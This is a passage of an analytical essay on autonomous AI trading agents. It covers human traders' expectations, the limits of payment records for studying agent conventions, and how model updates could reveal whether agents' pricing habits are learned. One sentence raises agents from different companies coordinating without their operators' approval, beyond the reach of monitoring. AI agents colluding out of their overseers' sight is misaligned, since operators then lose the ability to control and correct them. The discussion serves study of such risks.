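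Adoption is likely to differ between markets. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders in finance expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while. Their jobs are at stake, so their forecast is not neutral, but the experiments with anonymous agents do leave out relationships between traders.

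Payment records would show how much deployed agents trade, but not whether they follow conventions, because most records hold only an amount, a time and two accounts. Researchers would also need the offers that came before each payment, including those that failed, and a way to tell which accounts belonged to agents and which models they ran on. The companies on each side might hold only their own half of this information and might have commercial reasons to keep their prompts secret. These gaps would also make it hard to detect agents from different companies coordinating in ways that none of their operators had approved.

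Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that researchers know very little about how agents behave in complex, real-world settings with many other agents. Routine software updates could help them learn more. Suppose a large shopping service changes its model on a known date, and its buying agents stop splitting the difference. Sellers' agents whose model and prompts stayed the same would then face different buyers. If these agents changed their offers over the following weeks, even to customers of other services, their earlier behaviour probably depended on what they expected buyers to do. If they kept proposing the midpoint to everyone, the behaviour was more likely a habit that came with the model.
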